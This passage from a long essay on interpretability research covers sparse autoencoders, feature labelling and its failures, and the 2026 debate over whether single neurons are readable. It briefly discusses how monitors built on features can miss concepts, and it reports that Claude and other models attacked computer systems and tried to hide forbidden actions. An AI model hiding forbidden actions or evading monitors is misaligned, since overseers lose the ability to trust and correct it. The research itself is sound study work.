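The first term is the squared error of the copy. The second penalizes the total strength of the features, which pushes most of them to zero. The researcher chooses λ, the weight of the penalty.

Take again the toy network whose three neurons stand for "night", "bread" and "rain", with "dog" stored in the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0). A picture with only a dog in it gave the activation (3, 4, 0). A dictionary with all four directions (and no offset) can rebuild this exactly in two ways:

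| Explanation | Night | Bread | Rain | Dog | Total strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night and bread | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Dog | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

If λ is 0.1, the losses are 0.7 and 0.5, so training favours "dog". The encoder can learn to calculate "night" as the first number minus three quarters of the second, which gives 0 for this picture but still gives 3 for a picture containing only night at strength 3.

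A picture that shows night at strength 3 and bread at strength 4 has the same activation as a picture of a dog, so the autoencoder would wrongly detect a dog. The method depends on such coincidences being rare, which is a reasonable assumption if most features are absent from most inputs.

Barez and colleagues explain that the penalty requires each direction to have a fixed length of 1. Otherwise, the autoencoder could lower the loss by halving every strength and doubling the length of every direction, without making anything sparser. The penalty also makes features look weaker than they are. With the dog alone, the loss is (5 − *f*)² + 0.1*f*, which is smallest when *f* is 4.95 instead of 5. Newer versions avoid this weakening by dropping the penalty and keeping only the *k* strongest features for each input.

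### Writing the labels

A dictionary can have millions of entries, far too many for people to name. Ronge and colleagues describe the usual procedure:

1. Run a large amount of text through the model and collect passages that activate the feature, typically the ones that activate it most.
2. Show these passages to a language model and ask it for a short description.
3. Give the description to a language model and ask it to predict where the feature will activate in other passages.
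4. Score the label by how well the predictions match the real activations.

The label and its score are based only on what activates the feature, not on its effect on the model's output, so researchers use steering as a separate check. A feature labelled this way hasn't yet passed McDermott's renaming test.

### From 512 neurons to the Golden Gate Bridge

Bricken's team studied a single-layer transformer with 512 neurons. One neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The team trained autoencoders on 8 billion of the layer's activations, with dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 features, and focused on a dictionary of 4,096.

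They had first tried to build a language model whose neurons would each have one meaning, and concluded that this approach couldn't work. Suppose there are four equally common kinds of passage, A to D, each followed by its own word, and the model has one neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron responds only to A, the model predicts A's word perfectly and guesses among three words the rest of the time. Its average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron responds to both A and B, the model always guesses between two words, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. The neuron with two meanings gives the lower loss, even though there is no superposition. This resembles the traffic example, where the single concept "reason to stop" worked as well for the car as two separate concepts would have.

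Anthropic decided to scale up because of these results. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether a model is really made of features or whether features are only a convenient description. They also hadn't found a satisfactory metric for judging a dictionary, so they considered whether people could interpret what activated each feature, whether the feature's effects fitted that interpretation, and how much of the layer's function the features explained.

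In 2024 the company applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. The largest dictionary had about 34 million features, all from the residual stream at one point in the middle of the model. Ronge and colleagues' summary of the paper lists features for the Golden Gate Bridge, transit infrastructure, errors in code and sycophantic praise. Many features responded to the same idea in several languages and in pictures.

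Researchers could also steer the model by raising a feature's value. When asked for the best way to get to a grocery store down the street, the model normally answered "Walk", but with the transit feature set to five times its highest natural value, it answered "Walk across the bridge". Anthropic also briefly let the public talk to a version of Claude with the Golden Gate Bridge feature turned up, and it kept mentioning the bridge in answers to unrelated questions.

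Ronge's team reproduced the basic findings on Llama 3.1, a smaller public model. One feature responded to coffee in English, German and Japanese. Turning it up changed the ending of "My favorite drink is" from a margarita to coffee. So these features aren't unique to one company's model, and anyone who doubts the method has to take into account that some features behave just as their labels suggest.

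### What the copy leaves out

A good set of features should also preserve what the model can do. One way to check is to replace one of the model's activations with the autoencoder's copy and measure how much worse the model predicts the next word. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimates that, with the best autoencoders of the time, one such replacement usually made a language model perform like one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power.

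The usual score hides how much is lost when a sparse autoencoder's copy replaces the original activation. It compares the resulting increase in the model's loss with the increase from replacing the activation with zeros. Suppose a model's normal loss is 2.0, its loss with zeros is 10.0 and its loss with the copy is 2.4. The copy scores 95% because it adds only 0.4 to the loss, while zeros add 8.0. But a good language model can need an enormous amount of training to reduce its loss by the last few tenths.

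Leo Gao, another interpretability researcher, largely agreed with Bushnaq's complaint. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied that converting a loss into computing power is difficult and that nobody knew how to evaluate these dictionaries properly, but he guessed that they could still be useful. That seems fair for finding one interesting feature, but it is less reassuring for someone who wants to show that a model has no dangerous ones, because whatever the copy leaves out has no label.

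### Splitting and absorption

The number of features depends on the size of the dictionary, which the researchers choose. In Claude 3 Sonnet, a dictionary with 1 million entries had one San Francisco feature. There were two in a dictionary with 4 million entries and eleven in one with 34 million, an effect called feature splitting.

Larger dictionaries can split features into more detailed ones, but they can also make a general feature fail to activate in some cases where it should, a problem called absorption. Splitting alone would be harmless, because people could choose the level of detail they needed.

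The loss makes absorption more likely. Suppose a model represents the word "short" with one direction for "starts with S" and another, at right angles to it, for the rest of the word's meaning, each at strength 1. Two features, one for each direction, would rebuild this activation with a total strength of 2. A single "short" feature that points halfway between the two directions can rebuild it just as well with a strength of √2 (about 1.41). The penalty is therefore lower if the autoencoder uses only the "short" feature and leaves "starts with S" at zero.

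Chanin and colleagues (2024) found this pattern in real models, in *A is for Absorption*. A feature that seemed to detect words beginning with S failed to activate on "short", because a more specific feature for that word activated instead. The label "starts with S" describes nearly everything that activates the feature, so the passages that activate it most wouldn't reveal the words it misses. Someone would have to test a list of S words and check which ones don't activate it.

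Suppose a company monitors its model with a feature labelled "poisons", but one poison has a feature of its own. The monitor would miss that poison even though the model represents it as a poison. The concept of a poison is still a good unit here, and the model may use it consistently. The error comes from the sparsity penalty used to train the autoencoder.

### Dictionaries that disagree

If a model had one correct list of features, different autoencoders should find roughly the same list, or at least parts of it. Leask and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* by moving features from a large dictionary into a small one. Some could replace a similar feature already there. Others improved the reconstruction when added, so the small dictionary had missed something.

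Leask's team also trained a second autoencoder on the directions in the first one's dictionary, to see whether the features could be broken down further, and many could. A feature for Einstein split into features for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Bigger dictionaries therefore contain some finer detail, as the microscope comparison suggests, but also some compounds that a smaller dictionary would express as a sum.

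An autoencoder's random starting weights, like its size, affect which features it finds. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their starting weights. When the autoencoders had 131,000 features and were trained on a layer of Llama 3 8B, only about 30% of the features turned up again from a different start.

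Two dictionaries can differ and both be accurate, much as two maps can divide a city into different districts. Accepting this means no longer assuming that any particular feature is one of the model's own basic units. A missing feature is also unreliable evidence that the model lacks a concept, since one dictionary may have no feature for deception while another, trained on the same model with the same data, has one.

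### Features in networks that have learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, asked what happens when there is nothing to discover. They took language models with between 70 million and about 7 billion parameters from the open Pythia family, and trained autoencoders on several versions of each:

- the normal trained model
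- models with random weights, including the original model before any training
- a control, in which the trained model received a fresh random vector for every word, so that "coffee" never looked the same twice

For each dictionary, a large Llama model labelled 100 randomly chosen features. It then received passages with some words marked and used each label to judge whether the marks showed where the feature was active. For the largest Pythia model in the study, the label scores for the trained version overlapped with those for the random version, which had learned nothing, while the control scored close to chance.

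A network with random weights still receives a consistent vector for the word "coffee" and scrambles it in a consistent way, so an autoencoder can find a direction for the word, and the label "the word coffee" is correct. Heap and colleagues suspect that the sparse structure is already in the text and survives the scrambling, though they leave the mechanism open.

The random network's coffee direction carries information, but the network hasn't learned to do anything with it, so it isn't a representation in the way Toto's nodes were. A high label score can't show whether a network has learned to use a direction, because the score only measures whether the description matches the activations.

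The trained and random networks did differ in how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model reads. Heap's team measured this spread in bits. A feature that responds to a single token scores 0, and one that responds equally to four scores 2. In the trained models, activity was more spread out for features in later layers, as one would expect if they stood for ideas rather than words. In the random models, features responded to only one or a few tokens at every depth. Training does seem to produce more abstract features, but this difference doesn't show up in the standard scores.

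Some evidence conflicts with this. Bricken's team had found that label scores did separate trained one-layer networks from random ones, and Heap's team found a clearer gap for their smallest models than for their largest. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after a study in which a standard brain scan analysis seemed to show a dead salmon responding to pictures of people, reports that several methods other than autoencoders can also produce plausible explanations of random networks. These include methods based on intervening in the network. The remedy is to run the same interpretability analysis on a random network and report only findings that go beyond the random network's results.

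### The coffee feature and the coffin

Ronge's study, published in January 2026, used ready-made dictionaries with about 32,000 features for each of Llama 3.1's 32 layers. OpenAI's o4-mini had written the labels. A feature in layer 29 labelled "references to coffee" responded to "coffee shop" but also to "coffin".

The researchers steered strongly against this feature and gave the model the start of a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral. The ordinary model continued with a coffin, while the steered model wrote "casket" instead. The steered model could still discuss the object, so the steering probably suppressed the string "coff". Similarly, a feature labelled as the word "Morocco" turned out to respond to "mor", as in "morsel" and "morals".

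Coffee is a much more common topic than coffins, so most of the passages that activate "coff" are about coffee, and a model that reads them will suggest "coffee" as the label. Kirsh's robot, which recognised doors by two corners, had the same problem. One sentence about a coffin at a funeral would expose the mistake in the coffee label, but someone has to think of writing it.

Other labels were too vague to tell features apart. Five features in layer 18 had labels about coffee, including one about cafés and one about coffee's cultural significance. The researchers chose ten terms to suit each label and tested all five features on all the terms. The feature with the matching label had the strongest response for only two of the five sets of terms. One of the five, labelled "drinks, particularly wine and coffee", didn't respond to "coffee" on its own but did respond to "cup of poison". A feature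 in layer 15, labelled as mentions of climate change, was active on more than 96% of tokens.

Steering was also imprecise. When the team strengthened a tennis feature slightly, the model's stated favourite sport changed from baseball to soccer. It mentioned tennis only when they strengthened the feature further.

Some labels held up well, including fairly abstract ones for regret, for phrases like "would have" and for making lists. The study uses hand-picked examples, so we can't estimate from it what share of labels are wrong. The study argues that a few faults this easy to find are enough to worry anyone who would use the features for safety. That is right, but a wrong label doesn't show that the feature has no correct one, since "words containing coff" would have passed both of the study's tests.

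### Google DeepMind's comparison

By March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had stopped prioritising sparse autoencoders, mainly because of a practical test described in *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks*. The team tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including requests unlike those in the training data. Sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline, a result AI Frontiers also reports.

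That baseline was a linear probe, which learns a single direction from examples already labelled as harmful or harmless. An autoencoder is trained without those labels to describe the whole activation, so it may leave out some of the information about harm or split it across several features. Barez and colleagues likewise recommend probes and similar methods when researchers know which concept they want, and autoencoders when they want to discover which concepts are present.

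In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda, who led the team, said that it had spent the first half of 2024 improving autoencoders' scores on some "pretty mediocre metrics", and that he didn't think he had learned much from this. In December 2025 the team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced a broader change. The team would choose specific safety problems and measure its progress on those, instead of trying to reverse-engineer networks in full.

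The March result suggests that networks do contain human concepts, though people sometimes cite it as evidence that they don't. Harmful intent is a human category, and a single direction in the model's activations picked it out better than the sparse autoencoder did. The robots' builders rarely had a simpler method to fall back on. When Shakey's routine failed to find a box, no simpler detector could find it reliably.

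### Hendrycks and Hiscott's objection

In a May 2025 AI Frontiers commentary, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott treat readable AI reasoning as an unproven assumption. They compare neural networks to the weather, which meteorologists don't predict by tracing every molecule. A modern model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind might take less than a kilobyte. If such an explanation were accurate, they argue, the model could probably have been far smaller. A shorter description has to leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

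They also cite earlier results in the field. In one case, researchers found a clear pattern in the sentences that most activated a neuron in the language model BERT, but the pattern vanished when they used another set of texts. In another, DeepMind spent months tracing how its 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model did one task, and the parts it identified worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly.

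The argument about size is convincing against the hope of explaining a whole model in a paragraph. It is weaker against a dictionary with 34 million entries, since a person can look up the few that matter for one question. The argument about odd cases is stronger, and absorption is a good example of such a case.

Hendrycks and Hiscott still use human concepts. They recommend representation engineering, which looks for patterns across many neurons that correspond to characteristics such as honesty, and then strengthens or weakens those patterns. This could hardly work unless networks had internal states that match those words at least roughly. They object to trying to understand a network by building up from its small parts, so they reject the ambitious version of premise 3, in which nearly everything in a network is a readable feature, but they rely on the modest version.

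Some researchers in the field concede part of this criticism. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that methods for decomposing networks lack solid theoretical foundations. The paper has authors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and many other groups.

The defenders have several answers, though most were not written as replies to Hendrycks and Hiscott. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had argued a month earlier that interpretability could help people learn from the useful patterns that AI finds in DNA and proteins, which are otherwise hard to understand. He hoped for something like an MRI scan for AI within five to ten years. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that important discoveries often come from curiosity, and that Newton or Darwin could hardly have said in advance how their work would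 be useful. This argument supports continuing the research, but it would apply equally well to a programme that was going to fail.

A more direct answer is that sparse autoencoders improved and people found uses for them. A June 2026 report in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* still described them as "a valuable tool". Another answer, which Cammarata argues for in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, is that the second network was unnecessary because single neurons are readable after all.

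### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic pursued the larger ambition of fully understanding models for longer than Google DeepMind did. Its interpretability team's main aim was to break models into interpretable parts and describe how the parts interact. On 3 December 2026, Jack Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had moved away from this aim over the past year. It now favours work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with research that describes a model's thinking at other levels of detail.

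Lindsey begins with reasons for urgency. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read only the output may miss problems. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Claude and other models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to hide forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it did so.

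An investigator with a question like that doesn't need a complete dictionary. Anthropic has other tools for answering it, including one from *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) that turns a whole activation into a passage of text. The change is weak evidence that full decomposition is impossible, since a team could set aside a sound long-term project for the same reasons. But it comes three years after *Towards Monosemanticity*, and a complete catalogue, had one been close, would have been very useful for these investigations.

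### Which troubles the robots had too

Absorption and weakened strengths result from the penalty chosen for training, and a different training goal can reduce them. They have no interesting counterpart in robotics beyond nuisances such as the floor-tile texture that Shakey's camera picked up, which had little to do with symbols.

The coffin example is a closer match. A label that people test only in ordinary surroundings can be wrong in unusual ones, as with both Kirsh's door and "coff". Using neurons or probes instead of an autoencoder wouldn't solve this problem, because they can also respond to something that usually accompanies the concept in their label.

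Feature splitting and disagreement between dictionaries most closely match the diagnosis that the robots had the wrong units. Brooks complained that no general-purpose list of objects could suit every task, and Konidaris and colleagues later proved that a robot's skills determine which distinctions its planner needs. A sparse autoencoder has no tasks or skills to guide its choice of features. Its loss rewards accurate reconstruction of an activation from few features, regardless of how the rest of the network uses that activation. One San Francisco feature may be right for a question about geography and eleven for a question about neighbourhoods, but the loss can't determine which of them the model uses.

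That weakness comes from the list being general-purpose, not from its use of human words. The probe for harmful intent was built for one task, and the people who trained it had already defined success. Konidaris's door symbol also worked because it served a particular action. In both cases, a readable category worked well once a task had set its boundaries.

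## The 2026 case for reading single neurons

The features that a sparse autoencoder finds depend on its size, its penalty and its random starting weights, whereas neurons are part of the model itself, and its later layers use their outputs. Interpretability researchers turned to autoencoders mainly because single neurons seemed unreadable, but in 2026 several groups argued that most neurons are readable.

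### Cat faces, car fronts and a median score of zero

The standard example of a polysemantic neuron, found in the early image-recognition network InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) also presented a circuit, a group of connected neurons that do one job, in which a car feature seemed to spread into several dog neurons. They took this to mean that the network had stored the car feature in the dog neurons, where later neurons could recover it. They could easily interpret almost none of the neurons in the network's last layer.

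Neurons in language models looked even harder to interpret. In 2023 Bricken's team rated the interpretability of neurons in its one-layer transformer on a scale from 0 to 14. The median neuron got 0, which meant the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. That same year, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found that about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by its most generous measure.

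*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) lists two further reasons why the field gave up on reading single neurons. Representations seemed to change from layer to layer, which made it hard to relate neurons in different layers. Recalling a single fact also seemed to involve many neurons.

A low score can mean that a neuron mixes unrelated things, or that the rater or the labelling program wasn't good enough. Labelling improved quickly. By October 2024, *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang et al., 2024) had described every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A small model wrote the descriptions cheaply, and they scored about as well as a human expert's on automated measures.

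### What a neuron adds

The neurons of a transformer sit in blocks called MLPs (multilayer perceptrons), one in each layer. In Llama and Qwen models, a neuron calculates two numbers from the residual stream, a gate *g* and a value *u*. Its activation is

$$a = \mathrm{SiLU}(g) \times u, \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(g) = \frac{g}{1 + e^{-g}}$$

The neuron then adds *a* times a vector *w* to the residual stream. Since *w* doesn't change after training, the neuron can only move the stream along one line, forwards or backwards.

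If *g* is 4, SiLU(*g*) is about 3.9. With *u* at 2 the neuron adds about 7.9*w*, and with *u* at −2 it subtracts the same amount. If *g* is −4, SiLU(*g*) is about −0.07, so the neuron adds almost nothing. Adding *w* and subtracting it can mean different things, so Cammarata counts the positive and negative sides of a neuron separately and calls each one a pole.

Researchers can therefore look for a neuron's meaning in what activates it or in what it adds to the block's output. They also have to decide where to measure. Suppose a block has two neurons with *w* vectors (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6), and only the first is active, at strength 5. The block's output is (3, 4). The activations show that only one neuron is active, but someone who looks only at the output sees two nonzero numbers and may conclude that the computation is distributed.

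### Small circuits made of neurons

Earlier studies comparing neurons with learned features had mostly looked at the block's output. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked at the activations instead and found circuits about a hundred times smaller.

Their main test was grammatical. After "The parents", Llama 3.1 8B should prefer "are" to "is", and after "The parent" it should prefer "is". Some of the sentences put another noun in the way, as in "The athlete that the managers like". The researchers ranked the neurons by their estimated influence on the choice of verb, kept the top ones and set all the others to their average activation. They then calculated how much of the model's preference survived:

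$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m_{\text{circuit}} - m_{\text{none}}}{m_{\text{full}} - m_{\text{none}}}$$

Here *m* is the size of the model's preference for the right verb. Suppose it is 4.0 in the full model, 0.5 when every neuron is set to its average activation, and 3.8 when only the neurons outside the circuit are. Faithfulness is then 3.3/3.5, or about 0.94. The researchers also ran the opposite test, setting the circuit's neurons to their averages and leaving the rest alone. If the preference remains, the model has another way of choosing the right verb and the circuit is incomplete.

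At first, autoencoder features gave somewhat smaller circuits than neurons. The usual way of estimating influence is noisy in deep models, and the gap closed when Arora's team replaced it with a better one. About 200 neurons were then enough for near-perfect results on both tests.

This shows that the circuit is small, but not that anyone can read it, since 200 incomprehensible neurons would score just as well. Better evidence that the neurons are readable comes from a second task, in which the model had to name the capital of the state containing a given city. Small sets of neurons handled the intermediate step from the city to its state, and steering them changed the answer.

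### Cammarata's retrained image network

Nick Cammarata, now at the AI startup Goodfire, re-examined InceptionV1 and concluded that he and his co-authors had misread it. The cat-and-car neuron was responding to a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of an MIT Technology Review report. In his October essay, Cammarata adds that no later neuron reads the combination of dog neurons that supposedly stored the car. He knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

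Cammarata blames the unreadable last layer on faults in InceptionV1's design. Engineers have since found ways to help deep layers learn. When he retrained the network with these improvements, without changing its size or training data, 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret. The readable neurons were a side effect of changes meant to improve learning, whereas SRI had painted Shakey's rooms specifically to make them easier for the robot to see.

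Versions of the network across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly readable. A small version has one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one has separate neurons for particular cars. In the calculation by Bricken's team, a neuron with two meanings gave a lower loss than a neuron with one, and any two kinds of passage would have worked equally well. Cammarata found, however, that when a real network has to group things, it usually groups related ones.

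His evidence for language models is less complete. In what he calls preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model, roughly 90% of poles had one main function, often with minor related ones. About 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% remained unexplained. He reports similar results for much larger models.

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron comes to detect new things that build on what it first detected as training goes on. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training would probably have called it polysemantic.

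### Goodfire's measurements

Cammarata and four colleagues at Goodfire followed the essay with a more technical paper in November. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model contains many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them.

They first tested how many neurons matter at any one time. For each token, they kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts of each layer and set the other 92.2% to zero. The model's loss rose by 2.9%, so a loss of 2.0 would become about 2.06.

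Even this small amount matters because, as Bushnaq complains about autoencoders, the last few hundredths of reduction in a model's loss can take a great deal of training. Even so, most of a neuron's influence comes from its strongest activations, above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, which people can also describe most precisely.

Next, Tigges's team sorted each neuron's activity into modes. Two activations belong to the same mode if the neuron does the same job in both, as judged by which earlier neurons drive it and which later neurons use its output. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. The paper acknowledges that some were truly polysemantic, such as a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for "tornado".

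AI agents then ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which the team tested in several ways:

- A judge model used the description to tell passages that activate the neuron from random text, and was right 95% of the time.
- A model guessed the neuron's strong activations token by token. When the real neuron was off, feeding in these guesses undid 73% of the damage that could be undone.
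- A model wrote new text from the description, and this text activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

Random text is an easy comparison. The feature that Ronge's team found, which responded to "coff" but was labeled as a coffee feature, would probably do well on the first test, since most passages that activate it are about coffee and most random passages aren't. It might also pass the third, because text about coffee is full of "coff". The token-by-token test is stricter, but a description that is wrong only in rare cases would still lose few points.

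### One "John" for two people

Jasmine Shone, an Anthropic research fellow, and Lisa Dunlap of Anthropic judged neurons mainly by the vector each one adds. To put that vector into words, they used the Jacobian lens, a technique from Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues' *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) that finds the concepts a model is ready to mention.

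One neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active both when the model has to name the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it has to name the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it pushes the model towards the word "John", though judged by its inputs alone it looks like a strange mixture of hacking and scripture. The description Choi's team had published for it covers only what activates it and doesn't mention "John".

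In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also tested the two other objections to reading neurons. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of them. Making the model get a fact wrong usually did require changing many neurons, but these generally stood for concepts related to the fact, so a fact can be spread across many neurons and still be readable.

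Shone and Dunlap (2026) also tested neurons on practical tasks in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. They report that selected neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Google DeepMind had found a similar result for autoencoders. For steering, the neurons worked about as well as trained methods, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in altered models.

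### What counts as one concept

These percentages aren't comparable with each other, because each study counts something different.

| Study | What it judges | When it counts as one thing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cammarata | Each pole of a neuron | The inputs that activate it are related | About 90% have one main job |
| Tigges and colleagues | Each neuron's role in the network | The same kind of earlier neurons drive it and the same kind of later ones use it | Most have one mode, or one that dominates |
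| Shone and Dunlap | Each addition to the residual stream | The concepts it adds are related | Two unrelated concepts in about 1% of cases or fewer |

The number of things a rater finds in the "John" neuron depends on the method. Sorting its inputs by topic would give two, while looking at its output would give one. The Goodfire method could give either answer, depending on whether the same neurons drive the "John" neuron in both cases.

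Cammarata acknowledges that a single score is only a rough guide. His 90% rises to about 97% if two related jobs count as one, and falls, perhaps by a lot, if the small offshoots count as separate jobs. A neuron for the Titanic responds strongly to the ship and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so the count also depends on how weak an activation has to be before the rater ignores it. Faulty tools can also lower the number. People who looked closely at the Titanic neuron found that it was often detecting that the word "boat" was about to come next. The tool looked only at earlier words, so it missed this and the neuron seemed to have unrelated jobs.

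The opposite error, seeing a connection that isn't there, is more worrying, because a rater with enough ingenuity can connect almost any two inputs. A good safeguard is to test the connection on new cases. If the cat-and-car neuron really detects a V shape, it should also respond to V-shaped things that are neither cats nor cars. The history of the "iy" neuron explains how it came to respond to "do it yourself", but nobody who knew only about "iy" would have predicted that, so an accurate label would have to list both.

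Tigges and colleagues partly avoid the problem by first asking what a neuron does for the rest of the network, then whether its inputs seem alike. Their modes are similar in this way to the symbols of Konidaris's robot, whose symbol for an open door depended on whether the robot could drive through.

### More neurons in bigger models

The Goodfire sparsity figures came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by the LessWrong contributor inneratom-ai (2026), reports a similar test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The test allowed each model's loss to rise by at most 2.9% and measured how many neurons the model needed for each token.

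Bigger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the largest Gemma has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number it needed still rose about twentyfold. The other families of dense models, which have no experts, showed the same trend:

| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
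| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Part of this rise may come from the test, because larger models usually have a lower loss, so 2.9% of it is a smaller amount and the test is stricter for them. The result doesn't show that any neuron is unreadable, but nobody can read 286,000 descriptions to understand one token, even if every description is correct. Arora's team found a much smaller circuit because theirs only had to preserve a choice between two forms of a verb, whereas this test requires preserving nearly everything the model predicts.

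inneratom-ai also questions Goodfire's own figure. The Goodfire team left one expert alone, a shared one that processes every token. If the count includes it, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule instead of 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together brings the share needed down to 12%.

The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are, because it can send similar tokens to the same expert. In two mixture-of-experts models, sorting the tokens with a simple clustering program made neurons look almost as selective as the router did. The post doesn't extend this criticism to the model Goodfire tested, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

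### Which texts, and how much they explain

In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, another LessWrong contributor, testingthewaters (2026), asks which texts the Goodfire results come from. People want interpretability mainly for situations that nobody has foreseen, so a description that works on ordinary text hasn't been tested where it matters most. The post suggests testing descriptions on gibberish, rare tokens that make models behave oddly, system prompts, attempts to get around a model's safety training, and made-up patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. It also proposes that an explanation should tell you more about what the model will do than reading the prompt would.

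For safety, this is the strongest reply, because even a large collection of ordinary text may contain very few cases like the coffin example, which showed that the coffee label was wrong.

Other critics doubt that readable neurons would explain much even if the labels were right. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* quotes several replies to Cammarata. Chris Potts of Stanford University thought the essay was mostly a hunch and left the hard problems as hard as before. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that anyone understands less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. Neel Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the big picture significantly. Nanda also thinks the claim stretches the word "readable" too far, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped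 Prove AI* (2026).

It isn't clear how anyone could measure Hilton's percentage, but the general objection is sound, as it was for a robot like Genghis with a thousand well-named machines. Cammarata accepts that his findings aren't a full solution and that we don't yet know how much combinations of neurons matter.

Being able to read single neurons would still leave the residual stream unexplained. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is greater, but not in the neurons. One reason is that overlap everywhere would create too much interference. If this is right, Cammarata could be correct about neurons while researchers still need autoencoders or probes to read the residual stream.

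Researchers also disagree about whether single neurons can be read as they are. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) presents a method for splitting single neurons into simpler parts. The method compares a neuron's weights with the model's vocabulary and searches for directions in which a few words stand out sharply from the rest. It uses no text, so its results can't depend on a choice of texts.

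### What happens to premise 3

Premise 3 is that interpretability assumes a network's states divide the world into the categories that people name. The neuron studies support the modest version of that assumption, which is that many states divide it this way. Researchers at three organisations reached similar conclusions with different methods. They didn't train a second network to find the units, so the categories can't have been created by a penalty used in training one.

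They don't establish the more ambitious claim that nearly everything in the network is readable. The descriptions work best for a neuron's strongest activations. Even if only 2% of poles remained unexplained, a model with a million poles would have 20,000 unexplained ones, and a safety inspector could not tell whether any of them were dangerous.

The studies also suggest that "categories that people name" is the wrong phrase, because some neurons respond to categories that people had no word for but can describe in a sentence once they have seen what the neuron does. No programmer at SRI would have written a predicate for the shape that cat faces share with car fronts, or for every occasion on which the next word is "John". If many neurons are like this, Brooks could be right that a competent system uses different units from the ones people would have written down, and interpretability researchers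 could still read those units.

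## Understandable structure that is not one unit per word

Even if most neurons are readable, a network also represents things that no single neuron or feature stands for. Researchers have worked out a few of these cases in detail.

### Counting characters along a curve

Emails, source code and court rulings often have lines of a fixed width. A language model that continues such a text has to predict where each line will end. Its input tokens don't show how many characters they contain, so it has to learn to count the characters in each line.

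Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. In their main example, each line has room for 50 characters, the current line has 42, and the next word is "aluminum". The word needs ten characters, counting the space before it and the full stop after it. Only eight are left, so the model should start a new line.

Haiku stores the count along a twisting curve, although one number that grows along the line would be the simplest method. Gurnee's team found the curve by wrapping a collection of prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and averaging the model's residual stream for each count from 1 to 150. Six dimensions capture 95% of the variation among the 150 averages. By contrast, Barez and colleagues mention that researchers in the mid-2010s found single neurons in older networks that tracked line length.

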